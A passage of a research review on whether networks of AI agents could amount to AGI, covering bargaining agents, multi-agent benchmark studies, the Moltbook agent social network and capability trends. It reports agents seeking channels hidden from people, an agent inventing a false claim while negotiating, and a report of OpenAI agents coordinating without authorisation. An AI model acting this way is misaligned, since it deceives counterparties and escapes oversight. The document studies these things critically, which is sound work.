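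Instructions about bargaining style had little effect. Some employees asked their agents to be nice to colleagues, and others asked for hard haggling and low first offers. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from the higher asking prices they had named in the interview. Anthropic notes that this fits poorly with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies affected how their agents performed. The market was also a mild test, because friendly colleagues trading items like ping-pong balls had little reason to trick each other's agents, as a business with money at stake might.

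### How much of the owner gets through

Project Deal is the closest of these experiments to OLIVER, since the agents had to guess what their owners wanted and then commit them to it. Preferences that an owner could state as a number, such as an asking price, influenced the results, but the agents handled other preferences less consistently. One agent matched its owner's taste but not his needs when it bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Another, while arranging for someone to spend a day with its owner's dog, exchanged messages with an agent that made up a claim that it had just moved into a new home. A proxy can therefore put false information about its owner into a network as easily as true information, and the other agents have no obvious way to tell the difference.

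Where the owner has said nothing, the twin's answers reflect the model's own tendencies. In Peng's studies, the twins were more accepting of hiring by algorithm than the people they represented, and they rated targeted advertising as less intrusive on privacy. An agent with those leanings might accept a platform's data terms when its owner would have refused them. Cascio warned in 2007 that machine minds would inherit their makers' biases, and here the bias would favour technology companies. The correlations were also lower on political questions, so lobbying on an owner's behalf, which John Smart planned for twins to do, is one of the tasks for which the evidence is weakest.

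These shared tendencies matter more when there are many proxies, because a network of a million would contain far fewer than a million independent points of view. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and their average differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues calculated that asking ten people at random would give roughly the same error. Adding more twins wouldn't reduce it much, because averaging removes only the mistakes that differ from one twin to the next.

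Owners could correct some of this if they saw it. Weyl's warning about lost feedback applies because the people with weaker agents in Project Deal were broadly content and had no reason to complain or switch. Anthropic could see their losses only because it had run the same market four times.

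## 2024 to 2026: whether many agents together are more capable than one

Researchers judged the digital twins and the bargaining agents by how well each one represented a single person. The network hypothesis also requires that a group of agents can do things its best member cannot. Whether groups can do this was a practical question by 2026, as companies already offered systems in which several agents split up a job, and some researchers had begun to argue that AGI would first appear in such a group.

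### The patchwork argument

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) set out the fullest version of this idea in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They define AGI as a system that can perform any task people routinely perform, and suggest that a "patchwork" of agents may reach that level even though no single agent in it does.

Their argument starts from how uneven present systems are. A model may reason at doctoral level about one problem and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easier one. In late 2025, most models could not complete software tasks that take a person more than about three hours, though newer ones soon could. Agents built on these models differ further because developers give them different tools and scaffolding, and scaffolding that suits one field can make an agent worse at others.

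Cost also encourages specialisation. A frontier model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses often buy a cheaper one that is good enough. Tomašev and colleagues think specialised models might stay slightly cheaper even if frontier prices fell a lot. They therefore expect a market with a great many different agents.

These agents can then delegate. In the paper's example, a client wants a financial report, and none of the four agents involved has all the abilities it requires. Agent A coordinates the work and asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts revenue and net income from the filings, agent D runs code to analyse the trend, and agent A writes the summary.

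To do this on a large scale, agents need common ways to find and use one another. Two published standards that help are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects models to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents exchange messages. If enough agents with enough different skills join, the network can do whatever a person can. Tomašev and colleagues call AGI in this sense a "state of affairs" and name Drexler's AI services as a precedent.

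Each step is plausible, but the steps about skill and about cost support different conclusions. If agents specialise because no model can do everything, the group has abilities that its members lack. If they specialise because a general model costs too much, one model may already have the general ability, and the network only supplies it more cheaply. The financial example is similarly ambiguous, because B, C and D differ mainly in their tools, and an engineer could give all of those tools to A.

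The argument also depends on A choosing the right agent for each job and noticing when its work is wrong. A protocol lets A send a request to a legal agent, but it doesn't help A tell good legal advice from bad. Tomašev and colleagues say a patchwork AGI might form slowly as skills accumulate, or suddenly, when somebody introduces a smarter program for distributing the tasks. The sudden route resembles Bostrom's last missing ingredient, and it means a patchwork AGI would not necessarily be a soft takeoff.

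The pace would also depend on economics. Firms spent years reorganising around electricity and information technology before measured productivity rose. The same may happen with agents if they are expensive to install. If common standards make installation almost free, the network could grow faster than people build safeguards for it.

Tomašev and colleagues accept that there may be no clear moment when AGI arrives. They propose watching for networks that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone, over a wide enough range of subjects, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. They would still call a network a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if its agents set the objectives and hired people only for narrow jobs such as physical errands. People have a much larger part in Vinge's Internet trajectory.

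### Arguments from theorems and from organisations

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Holos*, similarly argue that a large population of specialised agents is a more plausible route to AGI than a single all-purpose model, and they describe a platform meant to host millions of agents. They start from the No Free Lunch theorem, which says that no learning algorithm outperforms all others on average across all possible tasks, and infer that a single model is unlikely to cope with the variety of the real world.

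The theorem can't support that inference. A million cooperating agents also form a single learning system, so they have no advantage across all possible tasks either. Performance on the tasks that exist in the world is what matters, and the theorem doesn't show which design does better on those.

Holos also shows that the number of agents on a platform can mean little. Each agent starts as a written profile that combines a role, a qualifier and a task, such as a privacy-focused senior analyst who visualises financial reports. The profile stays in a database until a job calls for it. The platform then assigns it an underlying model and adds tools from a repository of more than 8,000 tool servers. This makes it easy to have millions of agents, but they all derive from the same template, and many profiles must share each underlying model. Nie and colleagues add some randomness to the tool selection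 because they worry that agents with similar roles will converge on identical tools.

Three members of that group also worked on a paper with something closer to a proof. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare a single model that learns every task with a router that sends each task to a specialist. Suppose the tasks taken together vary in *D* independent ways, while each specialist's share varies in only *d*. With *N* training examples and *K* specialists, the errors shrink roughly as follows:

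single model: *N*^(−1/*D*)

specialists: *K* × *N*^(−1/*d*)

If *D* is 12 and *d* is 3, cutting the error to a tenth takes a thousand times as much data with specialists and a trillion times as much with the single model. Liao and colleagues also account for the router's mistakes, which become more common as the number of specialists grows, so they expect an intermediate number of specialists to work best.

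The result depends largely on the assumptions that the tasks separate cleanly, that the router's mistakes are negligible, and that the single model cannot exploit the structure of the tasks. Large networks may well learn some of that structure. Some contain specialised sub-networks and a learned router, a design called mixture-of-experts, which Liao and colleagues treat as an instance of the routing they analyse. The result therefore favours modular systems over unstructured ones, but the modules could all be inside one model.

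Their theorem holds for larger networks of agents only if the connections are well designed. They attribute the failures of existing multi-agent systems to bad design, and say that most current frameworks are multi-agent systems in appearance only. That makes it hard to know which failures would count against the theory.

In the group-agency section of *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues imagine agents that are already AGIs forming a superintelligent group, so their argument cannot establish that weaker agents would together amount to an AGI. They also explain why software might organise itself better than people. Copies of one agent could share the same goals, and a machine chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, so there would be little need for layers of management.

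Genewein and colleagues think the collective intelligence of human groups comes mainly from working in parallel, which gets round the limits on one person's time and attention, and from the diversity that specialisation brings. Today's groups of agents often benefit only from the parallel work, because each "specialist" is a general model with a different prompt. They leave open how much more intelligent than its members such a group can become.

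### How a group can beat its members

A group of agents can divide the labour, which saves time and lets each member concentrate on a small part of the material. It can also search in parallel. If one agent has a 10% chance of finding a proof, the chance that at least one of 20 independent agents finds it is about 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88). This works only if somebody can recognise a correct proof.

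Checking can help because a mistake is often easier to spot than to avoid. For example, a programmer can test code that she could not have written. But if the checker is a copy of the author, it may accept an error for the same reason the author made it.

Voting can help even when nobody can recognise the right answer. Suppose 11 agents answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The probability that at least six are right, and so that the majority is right, is about 75%. With 101 agents it is about 98%. Voting makes the result worse if each agent is right only 40% of the time, because a majority of 11 is then right only about 25% of the time.

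Voting improves accuracy here only because the agents' errors are independent. If all 101 agents make the same mistakes, the vote is right 60% of the time, the same as one agent.

Copies of one base model are somewhere in between. As with the digital twins, pooling their answers removes errors that differ between copies but not errors that every copy learned. Suppose each agent is right 60% of the time, and that all the agents give the same answer on half of the questions and err independently on the other half. A vote of 101 agents is then right about 79% of the time, and adding more agents cannot raise that above 80%.

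*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) analyses a model of this kind to find when a budget is better spent on independent attempts than on one agent that thinks for longer. In the illustration, the vote's error can't fall below 20%, so a large enough vote will beat a single agent whose error levels off at 25% however long it thinks, but no vote will beat one whose error falls to 15%.

Mixing different models should help but is not guaranteed to. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, combined two small open models from different developers. Their errors became less correlated, but the vote's accuracy rose by only 0.3 percentage points.

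Discussion can make agents' errors more alike. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment on a standard test of knowledge and reasoning, five copies of a small model all agreed on a wrong answer to 16.4% of questions after debating, compared with 2.4% for five copies that did not talk. Discussion can also make a group less accurate. Suppose that in each round of a debate, 20% of the agents with a wrong answer correct it and 10% of those with a right answer abandon it. The group's accuracy then moves towards 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1), or 67%, wherever it starts. A group that begins at 50% improves, while one that begins at 80% drops to 76% after one round and keeps falling.

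### Teams on six kinds of work

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest controlled comparisons of single agents and teams. The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each alone and in four kinds of team with up to four agents. In the first kind, the members worked separately and a program combined their results. In the second, a coordinator assigned the work. In the third, the members debated with each other. The fourth had a coordinator but also let members communicate directly to some extent. Every arrangement had the same tools and prompts, and the researchers matched the total number of steps, so a single agent could take more steps than each member of a team.

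| Work | Single agent's score | Best team, relative to single agent | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.349 | +80.8% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 0.318 | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 0.629 | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 0.344 | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 0.522 | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 0.568 | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The average change over all teams and tasks was −0.3%, but results varied a lot between tasks. Financial analysis divides naturally among agents. One agent can study regulation and news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations, and the coordinator combines their findings. A single agent had to go through the same sources one after another and tended to cover too few.

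In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the last. A single agent could craft a stone wall in three moves by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and pressing "craft". A team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to a second, though every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did anything necessary. The team used its limited steps on messages about a task too small to divide.

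The financial result is close to the example in the patchwork argument and is good evidence that a team can help with that kind of task. But the members of these teams all had the same tools as the single agent, so the gain came from working in parallel and combining the results. The financial result doesn't show agents supplying skills that the others lacked.

Kim and colleagues also matched computing power only loosely. They equalised steps, but they estimate that the teams used between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent. The two software benchmarks had only 20 tasks per configuration, so the smaller differences on these could easily be due to chance.

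The researchers also found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent solved more than about 45% of the tasks. Part of the reason is that there is less room for improvement, while the overhead of coordination remains. If this holds for newer models, a team's advantage on any given kind of work will tend to disappear as individual models improve, which would weaken the case that a network will stay more capable than its members.

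Teams also fail in ways that single agents don't. Cemri and colleagues sorted these failures into 14 types in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). Kim and colleagues use this scheme and describe three broad groups: poor specifications, agents working at cross purposes, and failures to verify results. In their own tests, mistakes spread less in teams where a coordinator checked results before passing them on than in teams whose members worked separately.

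### Comparisons with equal computing power

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, controlled computing power more strictly by giving each system a fixed number of thinking tokens, the text a model produces while reasoning. Teams had to divide this allowance among their members. The questions required finding several facts in sequence, such as a film's director and then the city where the director was born.

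With a budget of 100 thinking tokens, debating teams averaged 37% correct and single agents 29%, but 100 tokens is too few for any useful reasoning. With 500 tokens, single agents averaged 39% and debating teams 38%. At every budget except the smallest, a single agent was either the most accurate system or statistically indistinguishable from it.

Tran and Kiela explain this with a theorem called the data processing inequality. A message from one agent to another summarizes what the sender knows. If the sender reads ten pages and passes on a paragraph that leaves out a date, the receiver can't recover the date from the paragraph. An agent with all ten pages could write the same paragraph itself and reason from that, so with ideal reasoning it never does worse than the receiver.

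Real models miss facts in the middle of long texts, and irrelevant facts make their answers worse. Tran and Kiela therefore predict that teams will catch up with single agents when the material is long or noisy enough, because a well-designed team may filter it better than one agent.

*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports a similar result with equal numbers of model calls. A tuned single agent improved on the original by 9.7 percentage points and a team with separate roles by 11.2, a difference that chance could easily produce. When the researchers let the team use two to three times as much computing power, it still tied with the single agent at 73.9%.

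Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's paper includes an audit of nine earlier studies, including Kim's and Tran's. It compares teams with two baselines. One is a single quick answer, which uses much less computing power than a team. The other gives the single model a computing budget comparable to the team's, for example by letting it make several independent attempts and take a vote. Teams beat the quick answer in 123 cases, but in 53 of those the advantage disappeared when the team was compared with a set of independent attempts.

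One of the nine, by Choi and colleagues (2025), compared debate among agents with a simple vote. On average, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, five agents in debate were right 71.5% of the time, and a vote on the agents' first answers, before any discussion, was right 74.7% of the time. Debate used more computing power than the vote and was less accurate.

Across 474 comparisons with the fairer baselines, teams were no better in 74% and scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average. These figures don't represent all research on the subject. One person chose and coded the studies, six of the nine were sceptical audits, and many of the comparisons test debate, which is only one way to use a team. Some baselines also matched the team's budget more closely than others.

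### Where groups come out ahead

The equal-budget tests mostly used questions that one agent can consider at once. Groups have a better chance of outperforming a single agent on longer tasks. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* compares how much less reliable an agent becomes over a long task with how much information is lost each time one agent hands work to another.

Suppose a job has 20 steps. An agent gets each of the first five steps right 99% of the time, but its accuracy falls to 98%, 96% and then 93% over the next three blocks of five. It completes the job 49% of the time. Four fresh agents that do five steps each would succeed 82% of the time if handovers were perfect. If each of the three handovers succeeds 95% of the time, the team finishes 70% of its jobs. If each succeeds only 80% of the time, the team finishes 42%, which is worse than the single agent.

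The researchers tested this reasoning on a task of reconciling accounts. They measured how a single agent's performance changed as the job went on and how much a handover reduced performance, and used both measurements to predict the results for jobs of different lengths. As predicted, the divided system outperformed the single agent at every length they tried. This is more convincing than a comparison of scores alone because the explanation came before the results, but the researchers tested only one kind of task, and a ledger is easy to divide.

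*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) also provides evidence for search by large groups. It tested 100 agents based on the open model Qwen3.8-27B, working alone, in teams of various sizes, or as one big team. Medium-sized teams did best. Between 10 and 20 agents, each additional agent raised the score by 1.27% when the agents worked in teams and by 0.64% when they worked alone. At equal cost, teams of ten also overtook agents that used GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model.

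In this test, a crowd of weaker models surpassed a stronger one, although Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that four chimpanzees do not make a human. But the result depends on the scoring. Only the best attempt counts, so another attempt can never lower the score, and this suits problems where someone can measure which attempt is best. The cost comparison is also uneven, because the smaller model's cost is based on processor time and GPT-5.6 Sol's on token prices.

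*Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) describes a system in which a manager splits a desktop or web job into smaller tasks, identifies which must wait for others, and runs the rest at the same time. The manager revises the plan as results come in. The system beat strong single agents by 3.4% to 25.5%, and it finished one set of long web tasks about 1.5 times faster. Several agents working at once may also use more computing power, so these results are better evidence that the arrangement is useful than that a group is more capable than one agent with the same computing power.

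Groups of agents tend to outperform a single agent when the work splits into independent parts, when it is too long for one agent to manage reliably, or when a dependable test can pick out the best attempt. They tend to do worse on short tasks in which each step depends on the last, because messages between agents add overhead but little benefit.

The advantage of multiple agents on long tasks may shrink as the software around a single model improves. Tomašev and colleagues list limited context among the bottlenecks that a collective could overcome, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up with a single agent when that agent uses its context badly. Better tools for keeping track of a long task would remove one of the main reasons to divide it among agents. The improved agent would not be evidence for a network either, since Kim and colleagues count a system as a single agent when one model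 makes all the decisions, even if it uses tools and reviews its own work.

### When no agent has all the evidence

In nearly all of these tests, an engineer could give the single agent everything the team had. A network of digital proxies would be different, because Ann's agent would have information about her that no other agent has. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment included a puzzle with this structure, in which five agents had to choose among four candidates. All five received the same four facts, which favoured the wrong candidate. Each also received two of six other facts, and all six together pointed to the right one.

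A single agent with all the facts chose correctly 92.5% of the time. The five agents in discussion were right 18.2% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Discussion still helped, since a vote among agents that didn't talk was right only 1% of the time on a similar budget. But the agents seldom told each other what they needed to know, and all five mentioned all of their private facts in just 6% of cases. Once an agent's four partners had all named the wrong candidate, the agent almost never dropped that candidate.

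The main model in this experiment was small and old by 2026 standards, so stronger agents might well share what they know. A network would still need them to reveal their private knowledge. In the case of Ann's bicycle, one fully informed agent can't simply replace the network, because Ann would have to trust that agent with her lowest price. She also has a good reason to want her own agent to keep that price secret, since a buyer who learns it has no reason to offer more.

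## 2026: open networks of personal agents

In studies comparing groups of agents with single agents, researchers chose the agents and set the task. From late January 2026, anyone could send their own agent to an open network and leave it there without a task. Such a network was closer than any laboratory test to the situation the network hypothesis describes, in which agents belonging to a great many people meet.

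### OpenClaw and Moltbook

Most of these agents ran on OpenClaw, software for building a personal assistant. According to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026), OpenClaw runs continuously on the owner's machine, and a message through any connected channel can set it to work. A language model such as Claude, GPT or Gemini supplies the intelligence. Mediafax's *Moltbook* reports that the software was called Clawdbot, in homage to Claude, until Anthropic asked for a change to avoid a trademark dispute.

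Owners shape their agents by writing text files. The three main files, SOUL, HEARTBEAT and MEMORY, set out the agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and what it carries over from one session to the next. Owners may prescribe anything from very little to nearly everything. *When Agents Talk* (2026) concludes that such an agent is more like a programmable persona than an independent actor. The persona doesn't have to resemble its owner, so an OpenClaw agent isn't necessarily a digital twin.

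Moltbook, a social network for these agents, opened on 28 January 2026. It resembles the discussion site Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and topic communities called submolts, but people are only supposed to watch. Its creator, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht, said his OpenClaw assistant wrote all the code, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*.

A person signs an agent up by telling it to read a file of instructions. The agent registers and receives an access key and a link. Its owner can use the link to claim the account by confirming an email address and posting a code on X. Before a post appears, the agent may have to solve a puzzle meant to prove that it is a machine. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes these puzzles as obfuscated maths problems. They are a weak barrier, because a person can have a program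 solve the puzzle and then post whatever they like. The agent returns on a schedule to read, comment and vote. At first it returned about every four hours, but by October the site's instructions recommended every 30 minutes.

### How many agents, and how many people

Moltbook soon claimed 1.5 million agents. According to Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), the security firm Wiz then found Moltbook's database unprotected and learned from it that about 17,000 human accounts operated the agents, or 88 agents per account. Security researcher Gal Nagli said he had used a single agent to register 500,000 accounts, Afisha Daily reports in *Появилась соцсеть для ИИ-агентов*.

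Counts of the agents that actually posted are much lower. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers the first three and a half days, with 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) contains 2.6 million posts from 78 days. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) covers the longest period, nearly five months, with 13.5 million posts and comments. The October figures come from *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), an analysis by the Brazilian magazine Exame.

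| Date in 2026 | Agents | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 31 January | 6,159 | Posted or commented (Holtz) |
| Up to 14 April | 175,886 | Posted (Gautam and colleagues) |
| Up to 15 June | 181,585 | Posted or commented (Lai and colleagues) |
| Up to 15 June | 30,076 | Kept a regular schedule and wrote at least ten times (Lai and colleagues) |
| 1 October | 2.92 million | Registered (Exame) |
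| 1 October | 214,000 | Registered and linked to a verified owner (Exame) |

The number of agents that had ever taken part barely rose between April and June, although the two teams collected their data differently. The ratio of 88 to 1 doesn't seem to hold for agents that stayed. When Lai and colleagues listed 845 regularly active agents with identifiable owners, each belonged to a different X account. So the serious participants were probably some tens of thousands of people with about one agent each, alongside a huge number of empty registrations.

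Meta said on 10 March that it had agreed to buy Moltbook and that Moltbook's team would join Meta's Superintelligence Labs, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). Meta's stated reason was that the site would open "new ways for AI agents to work for people and businesses", according to the Associated Press's *Meta to acquire Moltbook the social network for AI agents* (2026).

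The site was still running in October, but a few accounts dominated it. In Exame's sample of 24,538 posts, the ten most active accounts wrote 6% of the posts during the viral phase and 52% between June and September. One account averaged 410 posts a day, although the public limit of one post every half hour allows only 48. Posts about engineering agents rose from 15.7% to 27.6% of the sample, while posts with words related to consciousness fell from 5.4% to 1.1%. The sharpest change came in June, three months after the sale, so Exame didn't attribute the change to Meta.

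### Replies

In the first days, agents rarely had back-and-forth exchanges. Holtz found that 94.6% of posts received a comment, and half of the first comments arrived within 24 seconds, but 93.5% of comments received no reply. If one agent had replied to another, there was only about a 20% chance that the second had ever replied to the first, compared with 30–70% on some human networks. A third of all messages were exact copies of others, and seven templates, some advertising a cryptocurrency, made up 16% of messages.

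Three and a half days is a short time for agents that check in every four hours. But Ning Li's sample covers fourteen days, 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments, and 93.8% of those comments also replied directly to a post rather than to another comment. Neither sample covers the later months, when agents had instructions to check their notifications much more often.

On a larger scale the network looked more human. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 agents. As in human communities, a few participants did most of the writing, a few posts drew most of the attention, and interest in a post faded in a similar way over time. Unlike in human communities, a post's upvotes did not rise in proportion to the size of its discussion. These regularities are weak evidence of conversation. Holtz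 found that fewer than three links on average separated any two connected agents in the reply network, but he pointed out that such patterns can arise without social interaction. If thousands of agents separately answer a few popular posts, those replies are enough to connect nearly all of them.

### Learning

An agent on Moltbook can retain a lesson only in its stored files or in the text it sees at the time, because its model stays fixed after training. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) compares the agents to programmers who take part in the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow alongside their jobs.

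Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether taking part changed what agents wrote. They took, for example, ten consecutive posts by an agent, picked out the three with the most votes and the three with the fewest, and measured whether its next ten posts were closer in meaning to the popular ones. The results were almost identical when they shuffled the votes at random, so agents weren't moving towards what the community rewarded. Commenting on a post had no measurable effect either. An agent's next 20 posts were no closer in meaning to that post than its previous 20 had been, and the same was true of random posts from the same day that it had not commented on.

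These tests only measure what agents write on Moltbook. An agent that learned a fix for a software error there could apply it for its owner without posting about it, and nobody has measured how often that happened.

Over a longer period, agents did change, mainly by repeating themselves more. Lai and colleagues measured the distance in meaning between texts on a scale where identical texts score 0 and two unrelated Reddit posts score about 0.89. Texts written by one Reddit user in a week were 0.79 apart on average, while those written by one Moltbook agent were only 0.49 apart. The agents' average fell by about 0.013 a week over their first four weeks, while the Reddit users' average did not fall. Agents' texts also moved closer to the most similar texts by other agents, but by only 0.0024 a week, and this trend was no longer clear when the researchers compared older and newer agents in the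 same week.

Li and colleagues, by contrast, did not find that the site's early posts became less varied over time. Both results can be right, because Li's group looked at everything published each day, while Lai's group followed the same agents over time. New agents could have kept the site as a whole varied while each older agent became more repetitive. The evidence that agents grew more alike is weak, and an agent that repeats itself isn't learning much from other agents.

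### Norms and institutions

The best evidence for shared norms comes from agents' responses to risky advice. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026) found that 18.4% of posts urged other agents to do something. When such a post looked risky, other agents were more likely to object or warn against it. Manik and Wang suggest that this may be a rudimentary form of social regulation without moderators. But companies train language models to warn people about dangerous instructions, so thousands of agents could issue the same warning without any shared norm. The study had no records of what the agents did next, so it can't show whether the warnings stopped any of them from following the advice.

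*Governance by Design* (2026) reports a study by Yee and Sharma, who observed specialised roles and cooperation on tasks, but found that joint work succeeded only 6.7% of the time. The paper attributes the site's security failures to an "institutional vacuum". The exposed database contained about 1.5 million access keys, which anyone could use to post as somebody else's agent.

Li and colleagues found no lasting leadership in the period they studied. They mapped who commented on whom each day, and the most influential accounts kept changing. They also posted questions asking which users and posts mattered most. The agents disagreed, and some named accounts or posts that didn't exist. The later dominance of ten accounts is different because it reflects how often they post, not whether others follow them.

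Communities were easy to create, and most stayed empty. Holtz counted 4,532 submolts, 98% of them created on 30 January, and only 486 had any posts. By October there were more than 33,000, but 80% of the posts in Exame's recent sample were in "general". The site's most famous institution was Crustafarianism, a joke religion about lobsters and moulting that claimed 64 prophets. References to it fell from 16.7% of Exame's early sample to 0.7%. Ning Li's count starts much lower, at about 0.5%, presumably because he searched for different words, but it also falls by nearly two-thirds after the first week.

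Moltbook did have one working authority, its moderator. Schlicht said he had left his assistant to welcome newcomers, delete spam and ban people who abused the site. A founder appointed that moderator, so it isn't an institution that grew out of the agents' dealings with each other.

### How much people directed

Ning Li tried to use the timing of posts to separate automatic posting from human prompting. An agent on a schedule should post at fairly even intervals, while one that posts when its owner prompts it should be less regular. He divided the standard deviation of each agent's intervals by their average, so an agent that posts every four hours, give or take one, scores 0.25. He classified agents that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored as autonomous, 54.8% scored as human-influenced, and the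 rest fell in between.

The percentages are less reliable than they look. An OpenClaw agent can start work when a message arrives, so its timing can be irregular even while its owner is asleep. A person can also write every word in advance and publish it on a regular schedule. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* cites a finding that the four-hour rhythm did not show up reliably in the site's posting patterns.

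Ning Li's main check used a 44-hour outage after the security breach, when the site cancelled every access key. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the outage, 87.7% had irregular timing, which he took as a sign that attentive owners had reconnected their agents by hand. But he attributed a rise in regular posters over the next three days to scheduled agents that needed no reconnecting and returned before their owners, and the two explanations can't both be right. Neither the wording of the posts nor the type of owner correlated with timing, so they offer no independent support.

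Other evidence points to a large human role. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) notes that activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe, though this may also be because programmes running on people's laptops stop when the laptops are closed. Exame found 651 comments containing what looked like instructions or drafts left in by accident, some beginning with a note that the user wanted a short, genuine comment.

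The interviews by Lai and colleagues reveal more about what owners were trying to do. One owner "didn't really care too much about what it was saying" as long as his agent earned votes and avoided the spam filter. Others wanted surprises, fed their agents unusual material, and changed the material when the posts became repetitive. In a survey of 53 owners, 69% of those with more varied agents judged them partly on originality, compared with 39% of the rest. The researchers only observed the agents, so they can't tell whether valuing originality made the agents more varied. Also, only 18.6% of the owners they contacted gave usable answers. But the most varied agents seem to have had owners who kept giving them ideas.

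People set up the agents on Moltbook, usually chose the topics, and in an unknown share of cases dictated the posts, though the agents probably wrote most of the text. The more important gap between Moltbook and the network hypothesis is that few owners seem to have sent their agents there to get anything done for them. In Anthropic's office market, by contrast, each agent had goods to sell and a budget to spend.

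### The claims that a takeoff had begun

In the first week, agents appeared to discuss their own consciousness, denounce humanity, and look for channels where people couldn't watch them. Elon Musk called this "the very early stages of the singularity". Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, called it "one of the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent things" he had seen.

Karpathy soon changed his mind and called the site "a dumpster fire". The programmer Simon Willison thought the posts were "complete slop" and that the agents were acting out science fiction from their training data. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most popular screenshots either came from people's marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed on Moltbook.

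Ning Li looked for the first appearance of six themes that had made the news, and none came from an agent that posted at clearly regular intervals. One of the six, agents' habit of referring to "my human", came from the site's own instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with that day. His evidence on the rest is mixed. He argues that the announcement of the lobster church reads like human humour, but a language model can write such a joke, and one agent's owner said the agent had invented the religion while he slept. Posts on all six themes became rarer after the outage. Li attributes most of the decline to the loss of human prompting, although waning interest in the themes would have the same effect.

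Even if every post had been spontaneous, the posts would have been poor evidence of a takeoff, because language models could write about their own awakening years before Moltbook. A takeoff would require the network to become more capable, for example by solving problems in March that it couldn't solve in February, and none of these studies found such an improvement.

### The superorganism forecast

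A forecast from April 2025 had put unusually definite dates on a version of the network hypothesis. It predicted that by July 2025 people would arrange agents into companies, with AI managers directing AI staff. From August, "AI superorganisms", swarms of up to millions of agents that reorganised themselves with little supervision, would begin to replace those companies. In early 2026, swarms with different owners would start to cooperate deliberately, specialise and compete. By early 2027, AI as a whole would have more influence over humanity's future than people did, with no obvious sign of the shift.

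The forecast's first step was roughly right, since by 2026 businesses could buy systems in which several agents split up a job. Moltbook opened around the time forecast for agents with different owners to start dealing with one another. It had many agents but very little organisation. The agents seldom answered each other, rarely succeeded at joint tasks, and left most of their communities empty. By October 2026, there was no sign on the site that agents would overtake humanity within a few months.

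The prediction for 2027 is hard to test because, according to the forecast, no benchmark would register the change. Its intermediate steps are easier to check. The crucial one is that unsupervised swarms would outperform supervised teams, though the forecast included the possibility that this would never happen. Another prediction was that models inside closed laboratories would fall behind those that learned on the open Internet.

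The clearest case of large-scale coordination in 2026 nevertheless came from a company's own tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that hundreds of OpenAI's agents under test had coordinated without authorisation in July. The lack of organisation on Moltbook was therefore not a general limit on what large groups of agents can do. But copies of one company's model can coordinate much more easily than people's proxies, because they share their training and none of them has to keep an owner's secrets or serve an owner whose interests conflict with those of another agent's owner.

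## How gradual AI progress has been up to the end of 2026

The agents on Moltbook did not visibly improve as a group, but the models behind them improved throughout 2026. Two long-running series of measurements show how smoothly models have improved, and an outside investigation of one company offers some evidence on whether AI is now speeding up its own development.

### The capability index

AI models soon reach the top score on most benchmarks, the standard tests researchers give them, so no single test can track progress for long. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks on one scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which lets people compare models from different years. It fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) 150.

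Epoch AI estimates that the best score on this scale rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. In a later analysis, it dates the change to September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. It puts the pace since then at 14 points a year. The scores below come from that analysis, except the last, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November.

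| Released | Record-setting model | Score | Points per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 26 |
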